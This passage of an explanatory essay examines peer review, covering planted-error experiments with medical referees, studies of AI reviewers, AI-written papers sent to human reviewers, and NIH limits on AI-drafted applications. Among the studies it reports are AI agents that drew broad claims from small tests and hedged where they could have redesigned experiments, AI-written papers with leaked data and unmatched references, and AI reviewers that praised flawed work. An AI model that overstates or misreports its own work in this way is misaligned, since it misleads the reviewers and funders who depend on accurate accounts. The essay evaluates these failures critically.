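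The experiment was too small to tell whether withholding the proposals reduced agreement or made no difference. By the formula used earlier for ALMA's reviewers, agreement of 58.9% implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two panelists' opinions, and 55.2% implies about 0.16. If these estimates were exact, withholding the proposals would have removed much of the little agreement there was.

Panelists who saw only the CVs and summaries ranked applicants in much the same way as colleagues who had read everything. They couldn't have used any expertise, contributory or interactional, to judge the details of a plan they hadn't seen, so they must have relied on the applicant's record and the basic idea.

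The experiment measured agreement rather than success, so it can't show whether reading the proposals would have led to better choices. It also covered only the first stage, in which the council eliminates some applicants before sending the remaining proposals to outside experts. Li and Agha's results suggest that NIH panels learn more than they could from a CV alone, but those panels discuss a different kind of research and assign several people to study each application closely.

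### What citations can and cannot show

Nearly all this evidence depends on citations, which show how much other researchers have used or at least noticed a piece of work. Over thousands of grants, many of the accidents that affect individual papers average out. The main results also don't depend on citations alone, since Li and Agha found that a percentile score one standard deviation worse was associated with 14% fewer patents building on the research, as well as fewer citations.

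In the Novo Nordisk study, close reviewers' scores predicted all four measures of success, including attention outside universities. But the measures had correlations of between 0.88 and 0.97 with each other, and a project that produced many papers usually did well on all four, so the results are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

Citation counts also depend heavily on a paper's field and age. A hundred citations may be ordinary in one field and exceptional in another, and older papers have had longer to collect them. Researchers can adjust for both, but they can't easily adjust for the advantage of famous scientists, or tell whether a paper has many citations because it was right or because many people disputed it. Results that keep others from wasting years on a bad idea may attract few citations.

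A few very successful projects also strongly affect the averages. The median grant in Li and Agha's data had 116 citations, less than half the mean. A reviewer who correctly sorts hundreds of ordinary projects but misses one major discovery may do worse on total citations than one who guesses and happens to support that discovery.

The most awkward problem in comparing specialists with outsiders is that specialists also do much of the citing. A reviewer who works on a topic knows what other people in the area find interesting, and those people later decide which papers to cite. Part of the specialists' advantage in the Novo Nordisk data may therefore come from knowing their colleagues' tastes. That knowledge is still useful, since colleagues are often right about what is worth building on. But if all the specialists in an area wrongly dismiss an idea, they will give the proposal poor scores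 and then ignore the resulting papers, and the poor scores will look accurate in the data.

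## What errors human and AI reviewers catch

To test reviewers without relying on citations, researchers at medical journals deliberately put errors into a paper, sent it to referees, and counted how many the referees reported.

### Papers with planted errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted. They sent the altered paper to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 replied. The average report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses. The experiment mainly tested anonymity, so some reviewers saw the authors' names and some had to sign their reports, but neither condition changed how many weaknesses they found. Some reviewers thought they were doing an ordinary review, so the low count can't be only because people made less effort for an experiment.

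Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, later described what appears to be the same experiment. According to The Independent, he said nobody found more than five errors and 20% of reviewers found none. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, had been one of the reviewers and thought the count was misleading. She had listed three fatal flaws and offered to write a fuller report, but the editors never asked for one. She was sure many others had done the same. Smith replied in Times Higher Education that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong.

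Greenhalgh's own report shows that the count left out some flaws that reviewers noticed. But a reviewer who stops after three flaws has still reported more than the average, and stopping early can't explain why some reviewers found none.

A larger experiment at the BMJ tested whether training would help. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited about 600 reviewers and sent them three published reports of randomised trials, one at a time. Each report contained nine major errors and five minor ones. The major errors were weak methods, inaccurately reported data and conclusions that the results did not justify. The team had tested the first paper on three editors and two epidemiology students and removed any error that all five missed, so the remaining errors could all be found.

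After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received self-teaching materials, and the third had no training. The table shows how many of the nine major errors reviewers reported on average.

| Test paper | No training | Self-taught | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before training | about 2.6 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Second, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
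| Third, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found up to one more major error than untrained ones. The gap was smaller on the third paper and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others on training, mentoring and feedback and found no overall effect on report quality, although results varied a lot between trials. It also reports that the BMJ reviewers spent a little under two hours on each paper, with or without training.

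In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that patients were not really assigned to treatments at random. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed this out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study. Those who rejected a paper also found more errors overall, whereas one would expect them to find fewer if the low counts came mostly from people who stopped once they had enough to reject it.

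Many reviewers reached the right verdict without finding most of the errors. Untrained reviewers reported only about two major errors each in the second paper, yet 76% recommended rejection, which the researchers considered the right decision. One serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. This fits Boudreau's view that peer review filters better than it ranks, but a rejected author may fix only the two reported errors and submit the paper to another journal with the other seven uncorrected.

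Using several referees helps with some errors much more than others. If each of *k* referees independently has a chance *p* of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 60% of reviewers would notice an error, at least one of three referees will catch it about 94% of the time, but that falls to about 14% if only 5% of reviewers would notice it.

### Whether specialists catch more

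These experiments can't show whether reviewers close to a topic find more errors. Godlee and colleagues varied anonymity and signatures. Schroter and colleagues chose trials about medical records and communication, which concern every area of health care, so that no reviewer would be far from the subject. Anyone who understands clinical trials can recognise biased randomisation. Reviewers tended to miss errors of context, such as a mistaken claim about what earlier studies found, and knowledge of the topic would probably help more with those.

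Evidence on reviewers' backgrounds is mixed. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier observational research that linked long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers for a specialty journal with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. According to *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard*, no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted who would do well. However, an editor can give a high rating to a clear and thorough report that misses a fatal error, so these ratings are a poor substitute for tests that use planted errors. The trial that added specialist librarians to the review of literature searches is closer to a test of specialist checking, and the extra reviewer led to more rejections.

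### Why referees judge plausibility

A referee with two hours can only check what is on the page. A careful referee can quickly spot, for example, that a trial report gives the number of patients as 240 but the groups in its table add up to 228. But if an assistant typed some of the results into the wrong column, the averages might look normal, and the referee would need the original records to find the mistake. Even then, repeating the analysis could take days. Smith wrote in *Peer Review: A Flawed Process at the Heart of Science and Journals* that reviewers who ask for raw data and repeat the analyses are "vanishingly rare".

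Referees mostly ask whether the methods are suitable and the results believable, so their judgement of the methods depends partly on what they expected to find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. The researchers wrote two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers gave the identical methods higher marks in the positive version and found more errors in the other, apparently because a disappointing result made them read more critically.

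Some papers are also too large for a human reviewer to check in the time available. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The median paper came with 18 code files, and one came with 8,285. An AI system can read and run code much faster than a person, so it might add most to ordinary refereeing by checking code.

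### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

The largest trial of AI reviewing so far took place at AAAI-26, a major conference on artificial intelligence that reviewed its papers between August and November 2025. The organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. A frontier language model produced all of them in less than a day, for under $1 a paper, using credits OpenAI donated.

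The system reviewed each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. For evaluations and correctness, it could run Python code to test calculations. For significance, it could search the web for related work, but was told to cite only published work from relevant venues. It then wrote a draft, criticised it for unsupported claims and revised it.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system much as the BMJ had tested its referees, by inserting errors of these five kinds into published papers. The system caught substantially more of them than a simple review by a language model did, which is good evidence that the separate stages and tools help. Because the test compared only two kinds of AI review, it doesn't show whether the system would find more errors than a human referee. The model may also have seen some of the original papers during training, which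 could make the inserted errors easier to notice.

The team also collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the differences in average ratings between AI and human reviews, where a positive number favours the AI reviews.

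| What the statement was about | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Overall thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
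| Keeping minor issues in proportion | −0.38 |

These are opinions about reviews, from people who chose to answer and knew which reviews came from AI. The 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Only the human reviews came with scores, so an author whose paper was rejected had more reason to resent those reviews. ALMA's applicants similarly thought less of comments that came with a poor rank.

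Of the committee members who answered questions about the AI reviews, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it changed their view of the paper.

### Forty-five scientists check the criticisms

Kim and colleagues took a more direct approach and asked specialists to rate each criticism. They collected the original human reviews of their 82 papers, which the journals had published, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same early versions of the manuscripts. Each model could read the supplementary files and code. Then 45 scientists with expertise in the papers' subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, whether a correct one was significant,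 and whether it came with enough evidence.

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combines all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models scored about the same as the best-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

The comparison favours the AI reviewers in two ways. First, Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained a median of seven. Some of those seven were probably small corrections that the reviewer would have dropped under the same limit. If the combined measure is the share of criticisms that passed on all three counts, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good criticisms per paper (60.0% of the AI average of 4.2), and a best-rated human who wrote seven would have made about 3.4.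 Second, the AI reviewers had to support their points with quotations, while human referees often write briefly because they expect authors to understand them.

A single AI reviewer made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, compared with 25.8% for another human. About a quarter of the AI criticisms didn't appear in any human review. An AI reviewer therefore provided about as much overlap and new material as one might hope for from an extra referee, but a second AI reviewer added much less. Kim and colleagues report an overlap of 21.0% between AI reviewers and 3.1% between human reviewers.

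The human figures of 25.8% and 3.1% are consistent if the 3.1% is the chance that a single criticism from one reviewer makes the same point as a single criticism from another. The average human review had 8.8 criticisms, so the chance that at least one of them matches a given criticism from another reviewer is 1 − 0.969^8.8, or about 24%, close to the 25.8%. For AI reviewers, with 4.2 criticisms each, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.79^4.2, or about 63%, so a second AI reviewer would repeat well over half of the first one's criticisms. AI reviewers might therefore all miss the same errors, even on a large panel.

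The scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. Three accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a subfield's methodological conventions, lost track of material spread over long papers and many files, and treated minor issues as serious.

Kim and colleagues have since built an automatic test from the scientists' ratings and tried it on newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 48.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 50.5%. These are F1 scores, which fall when a system makes bad criticisms or misses good ones, so they aren't comparable with the 60.0% the scientists gave GPT-5.2. AI companies have released even newer models, and some of the weaknesses may have shrunk, particularly the trouble with long documents.

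### Predicting acceptance and being right

Another study seems to favour human reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI, and detection software classified 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. Nobody recorded which models had written them.

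Baumann and colleagues tested how well the average human score and the average AI score predicted acceptance for 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. They used AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores, where guessing would give 0.5.

Some of the human reviewers' advantage in predicting acceptance would appear even if their scores were no better than the AI's. The committee sees the reviews before it decides, so the scores influence the outcome they are used to predict. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and most were human. Suppose each paper has three human scores and one AI score, all four are random numbers, and the committee accepts the papers with the highest overall averages. The average human score would have a correlation of 0.87 with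 the overall average, and the AI score only 0.5, so human reviewers would look like much better predictors.

The committee can also be wrong. If three human referees overlook a fatal error and give a paper high scores, it will probably be accepted, and an AI reviewer that caught the error and gave a low score would be marked as predicting badly. Committees also often disagree with each other. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

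Baumann and colleagues' experiment gives better reasons to distrust AI scores. They had GPT-5.1 and a Claude model review 60 of the ICLR papers. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. The average of three AI scores would have a reliability of about 0.74, but this might only mean that the models share preferences.

AI reviewers seem to prefer a certain style of writing. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers without adding new science, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly better score, but it should not change a reviewer's opinion of an analysis they have already checked. The AI reviewers also asked many of the same questions whatever the paper was about. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no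 common phrase in the human reviews appeared in even 1%.

### Whether AI can do a specialist's checking

Specialists look closely at details that other reviewers skip, and AI reviewers can already do some of this. One of the *Nature*-family papers presented a faster way to simulate the motion of molecules. An AI reviewer read its code and noticed that a central calculation had no safeguard for cases where two of the stored molecular states were almost identical. It then ran the calculation on a small example and made it fail. Few human referees, whatever their specialty, would have tested the code this way.

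A human referee of the same paper asked for a comparison with an established simulation method, and asked whether the new technique would work with a more accurate and widely used way of treating electrons. These questions come from knowing what other researchers do and what they would want from the method. The AI reviewer had shown that the code could fail, but not that it had failed in any of the simulations the paper reported. A specialist would probably know how often such failures happen in practice, and so whether the problem was serious.

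An outside reviewer is most likely to lack this second kind of knowledge, and the 45 scientists found AI reviewers weak in it too. Searching the literature only partly makes up for the gap. The physicists Collins studied knew to ignore Weber's 1996 paper even though a journal had published it, but a reviewer told to cite only published work might well cite such a paper.

AI reviews are less useful to outside reviewers than to specialists. Some of the AI's criticisms are wrong, often because it has misunderstood a convention of the subfield, and an outside reviewer may not know the convention either. A specialist can discard the bad criticisms and keep the ones that would have taken days to find. An outside reviewer can confirm an arithmetic error or a program that crashes, but has to take the other criticisms on trust.

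The evidence is still indirect, because the Nature-family study had no list of known errors and the AAAI-26 test had no human referees. In a better experiment, researchers would plant errors that only people in a subfield are likely to recognise, then give the same papers to specialists, outside reviewers, AI systems, and outside reviewers who can also read an AI review.

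## AI-written papers and grant applications before human reviewers

Papers written by AI systems also test reviewers, because they contain errors that nobody planted. In early 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three such papers to a workshop at ICLR, the machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough to be accepted. In 2026, agents running on a newer model wrote two papers on questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, and those researchers rejected both papers.

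### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that wrote the workshop papers. The system generates research ideas and searches a database of papers to check that the ideas are new. It then writes and runs code for many versions of an experiment, repairs or drops those that crash, develops the most promising ones and writes up the results.

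The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on deep-learning ideas that had unexpectedly failed. The team gave the system this theme, and it produced about 40 ideas. People chose three, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each without editing it. The workshop received 43 submissions in all.

Reviewers could decline to review papers that might be AI-generated, but they did not know which ones were. The 2025 report says the organisers warned them that some submissions might be AI-generated, whereas *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) says reviewers knew that some were.

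One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that was accepted.

This was a fairly easy test. Lu and colleagues report that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of three papers has a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one will get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). One acceptance in three is below the workshop's rate, but three papers are too few to show that the AI's work was worse than average.

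The successful paper was about whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system added a training penalty that discouraged large changes in the network's internal representation from one step of a sequence to the next. It tested the penalty on artificial arithmetic problems and found that it did not help.

When Yamada and colleagues examined the paper and its code themselves, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This makes the negative result hard to trust. If the network has memorized every repeated problem and solves half of the new ones, it scores 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or about 79%. If the penalty raised its success on new problems from 50% to 70%, the overall score would rise only to 87%, so a 20-point improvement would appear as one of fewer than 9 points.

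They also found that the paper did not cite the 1997 article that introduced the type of network it used, misinterpreted one graph, and made a claim that another graph contradicted. It described the penalty so unclearly that readers might think it applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory), when it applied to the representations of the input symbols.

At least one reviewer seems to have made this mistake. Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reports, and the one who gave the paper a 7 summarised the penalty as acting on the hidden state. This reviewer reported being confident but not certain. The other gave the paper a 6 and chose the confidence level for reviewers who have quite likely not understood central parts of a paper, but still recommended acceptance, largely because the paper suited the workshop's theme. Neither report mentions the overlapping data,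 which would have been hard to notice without the code.

### Two papers judged by the people who set the questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and an author of that paper reviews what the agent produces. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access.

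The first question was whether researchers could break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the predictions less accurate, but not when changes in the data were harmless, and it had to work without access to the right answers.

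David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a score of 1, a strong rejection.

Nguyen objected mainly to the agent's reasoning. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen knew from experience that these particular signals don't work, so he or she accepted the finding but not the general claim. The agent had also proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. Nguyen recognised it as either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. The alarm also performed much worse on real data than on artificial data.

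Africa objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). The results did not hold up when the agent extended the test to ten traits. The agent also measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. A chatbot trained on cheerful text full of words like "wonderful" will use those words more often, so the count may rise even if its personality has hardly changed. Africa found the training data too small and the writing so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

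Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature searches and handling of large experiments. They said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. Africa was also surprised that training a chatbot to copy the style of a misbehaving one did not make it misbehave more broadly.

The agents repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents could therefore do much of what contributory expertise normally involves. They were much worse at deciding which experiments were worth doing. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

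Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes as the first agent. It did better in one respect, finding and using a dataset with a real shift in the data. The first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

### Why the verdicts differed

Africa and Nguyen were about as close to the questions as reviewers can be, which may explain why they were harsher than the workshop's reviewers. But the two cases differed in many other ways.

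| | ICLR workshop, 2025 | Shadow evaluations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AI Scientist-v2 | Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Research question | Generated by the system and selected by people | Set by human researchers |
| Papers reviewed | Best of several attempts at each of three ideas | One full attempt at each of two questions |
| Standard | Workshop that accepted 70% of submissions | Leading conference |
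| Negative results | Invited | Allowed, but the task called for a working method |
| What reviewers knew | Some papers might be AI-written | Both papers were AI-written |

A weaker system is unlikely to explain the harsher verdicts, because the rejected papers came from the newer model. Lu and colleagues report that their system's papers improve as the underlying models do, but they measured this with an AI reviewer. In an experiment on ICLR papers, AI reviewers gave higher scores after a language model had merely rewritten the text.

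The difference in standards explains much more. The Sakana team thought none of its three papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference, so it might well have rejected its own successful paper by the standard Africa and Nguyen used. The tasks also mattered, because the TabPFN agent ended up writing about methods that failed. This counted against it in a search for a working alarm, but the workshop had asked for papers about failed methods.

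Africa and Nguyen also had reasons to be biased. They had their own answers to the questions, knew that an AI had written the papers, and were co-authors of the study. In a side comment not meant for a real review, Africa wrote that the personality paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A reviewer who had never seen the human version couldn't have made that comparison. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this and have released the reviews for others to check.

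The reviewers' reasons are more informative than their scores. Nguyen needed to know the literature to see that the alarm already existed and to ask why the agent had rebuilt a rival method whose code was public. But anyone with research training could object to hand-picked traits or to a general rule drawn from a few failures. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same problems. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, although it gave minor faults about as much attention as fatal ones. Both papers were bad, so these results don't show whether it would also have rejected a good one. An outside reviewer with enough time could probably have rejected both papers. The specialists mainly helped by judging what was original and which faults mattered most.

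To find the overlapping data, the workshop's reviewers mainly needed the code and time to read it. Expertise closer to the topic would not necessarily have helped.

Researchers could separate these explanations by mixing AI-written papers with human ones, hiding which are which, and assigning both kinds at random to specialists and outside reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues that comes closer in one respect, because its judges had no work of their own to defend. Experts in the natural sciences compared AI-written papers with published papers by other researchers. However, an AI system might have found the published answers.

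The company Intology says that a paper by its AI system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading language technology conference with a higher standard than the workshop's. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions will produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time. Sakana's result is more trustworthy in this respect because the company submitted to only one venue and reported its two failures, although the team had already discarded other manuscripts privately.

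### A conference for AI authors

The organisers of Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and the AI to do a substantial part of the work. People could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three AI models reviewed each complete paper and scored it from 1 to 6. Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 then went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers.

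The human experts seem to have had doubts about many of the papers that the AI reviewers rated highest. Of the three models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest scores, which differed from the experts' by an average of 2.73 points. If its score was nearly always the higher one, the experts' average was at most about 3.3, and a 3 is a borderline rejection. The other two models' scores were much closer to the experts'.

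In one case, Gemini called a paper on making AI text more human "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable results. A non-specialist could have noticed the problem, because the paper described three datasets without a complete analysis of them.

The organisers' software also searched the web for every reference. It found nothing suspicious in 111 papers, or 44%. In each of the other 142, it flagged at least one reference because it could not match it to a real publication or detected another problem. The software may have failed to find some genuine publications, but a reviewer from outside the field can make the same check without understanding the research.

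Authors estimated how much of each stage of the work AI had done. Teams that credited AI with at least 95% of every stage accounted for about 23% of submissions and 15% of accepted papers. This implies an acceptance rate of roughly 12% for nearly autonomous work and 21% for the rest. The gap could be due to chance, and the estimates were self-reported.

The conference can't show whether human reviewers would miss weaknesses in AI-written papers under normal conditions. The experts knew that AI had played a leading part, and they never saw the 174 papers that the AI reviewers had scored lowest. No comparable human-written papers went through the same process.

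### NIH's limits on AI-written applications

NIH restricts AI-written applications before they reach reviewers. In a policy notice, NIH (2025) announced that it would not regard applications as applicants' original ideas if AI had substantially developed them or any of their sections. It also limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year, counting new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions but not training or conference grants. Both rules apply to applications due from 25 September 2025.

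NIH gave the number of applications as a main reason. Few investigators averaged more than six a year, but some had used AI tools to submit more than 40 in a single round. With three readers per application, 40 applications require 120 readings. If each panel member reads nine applications, that is the full workload of about 13 members. *Apply Responsibly* (NIH, 2025) argues that such numbers may also undermine fairness and originality.

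Applicants may still use AI for limited parts of preparing an application. NIH uses detection software to look for AI-written text. If it discovers a breach after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, disallow costs, withhold future awards or end the grant. NIH's notice doesn't define "substantially developed", so a researcher who has an original idea and asks an AI system to draft the whole plan can't easily tell whether that is allowed.

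The rules were still in force in the summer of 2026. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that an application counts towards the year in which an NIH advisory council is due to consider it, starting with the January 2026 meeting. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, updated in June 2026, tells investigators to track their own totals.

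In August the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, published guidance on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, the guidance requires researchers to disclose which AI tools they used and how, but disclosure doesn't protect them from a finding of misconduct. NIH bans its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques.

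R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others* reports that NIH has separately asked for comments on limiting investigators to between two and four research grants at a time. The limit would apply to the grants they hold, not to the applications they submit.

NIH's originality rule applies regardless of the quality of the proposed research, so a brilliant plan developed by AI still breaks it. The notice also doesn't report how well the AI-written applications scored, so it can't show whether reviewers were failing to recognise weak ones or were just receiving too many.

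### Fluent prose and other cheap signals

Outside reviewers can't check everything in an application, so they also rely on signs of competence such as fluent prose, correct jargon and the applicant's record. A sign is useful only if weak applicants find it harder to produce than strong ones do. The main argument that AI will weaken outside review is that applicants can use it to produce some of these signs with little effort.

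Suppose a share *s* of applications are sound. A share *f* of the sound ones and a share *u* of the unsound ones are fluent. The chance that a fluent application is sound is then

*s* × *f* ÷ [*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *u*]

If half of all applications are sound, and 90% of the sound ones but only 30% of the unsound ones are fluent, a fluent application has a 75% chance of being sound. If AI raises the share of unsound applications that are fluent to 85%, the chance falls to 51%, and fluency tells the reviewer almost nothing. If AI also triples the number of unsound applications, it falls to 26%. (These figures are invented.)

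Unlike a human applicant, an AI system has no career record for reviewers to consider. But a researcher can submit an AI's work under their own name, and reviewers would then see a genuine record attached to ideas that the researcher may not fully understand. This matters because reviewers seem to rely heavily on records, as the Dutch experiment with CVs and short summaries suggested.

NIH's limit of six applications a year per investigator may help a little with this problem. It gives investigators a reason to choose their best ones, so the decision to submit an application is again some evidence of its quality.

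The workshop case gives the argument some support. The reviewer who probably hadn't understood the successful paper praised how well it fitted the theme. That fit might suggest that a human author had thought about why methods fail, but here the team had given the system the theme and selected ideas partly for their fit.

AI can also imitate frankness about weaknesses, which readers normally take as evidence that authors understand their work. But when AI reviewers criticised the agents' experiments, the agents often added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments. Africa and Nguyen agreed that the agents had adequately discussed their papers' limitations, and Nguyen called the TabPFN paper's honesty "commendable", but the specialists still rejected the papers.

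The same papers are also evidence against the argument, because they were unpolished. Both exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. They cited 16 and 36 references, compared with 52 and 69 in the human versions. Both reviewers complained about the prose, even after a rewrite for clarity. Surface faults like these are probably easier to fix than poor judgement, so reviewers may not be able to rely on them for long.

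Reviewers may also see an AI system's real skills and wrongly assume it has others. A person who has run hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result has usually learned when a test is too small to support a conclusion. The agents did both and still drew conclusions from tests that were too small. Even a careful reviewer who checked that the code worked could have overestimated them.

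### What one specialist on the panel can catch

A panel may not need every member to see through a weak application, as long as one specialist does. Nguyen's review shows how this might work. An outside reviewer could have mistaken the alarm for a new method, but Nguyen could name the papers it came from. In the randomised experiment on medical proposals, reviewers close to a topic gave lower scores, perhaps because they noticed more faults.

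However, the specialist has to persuade the others. Suppose the specialist on an NIH panel of twenty gives an application a 7 and everybody else gives it a 3. The final score is 32, barely worse than the 30 it would have received had the specialist agreed with them. If the others defer to the specialist and vote 7, the final score is 70. Panels do tend to defer to specialists on questions of originality, so the reply is reasonable, but the panel then depends on one person being right.

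The panel also has to include a specialist. If a fifth of the available reviewers are specialists and the organisers assign three at random, about half of all papers will get no specialist (0.8³ = 51%). Funders and conferences do better by matching reviewers to topics, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the growth in submissions has made matching worse at AI conferences. AI can increase the number of papers on a narrow topic much faster than universities can train people to judge them.

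Grant reviewers face a further difficulty because the research hasn't happened yet. A specialist can recognise a good plan for an experiment on zebrafish hearts, whoever wrote it. But if AI developed the plan, its quality is weak evidence that the applicant can keep the fish alive, do the surgery or notice when a measurement has gone wrong. Preliminary results and a record of similar experiments would be better evidence of those abilities, provided the applicant did the work.

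## Reviewing OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

A complete mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, and a computer can do part of the checking, whereas a plan for a zebrafish experiment can't show whether the experiment will work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them written by an AI model it had not made public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

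### The release and the first corrections

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. These cover about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a Lean proof and 216 do not. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. It had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of problems, that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

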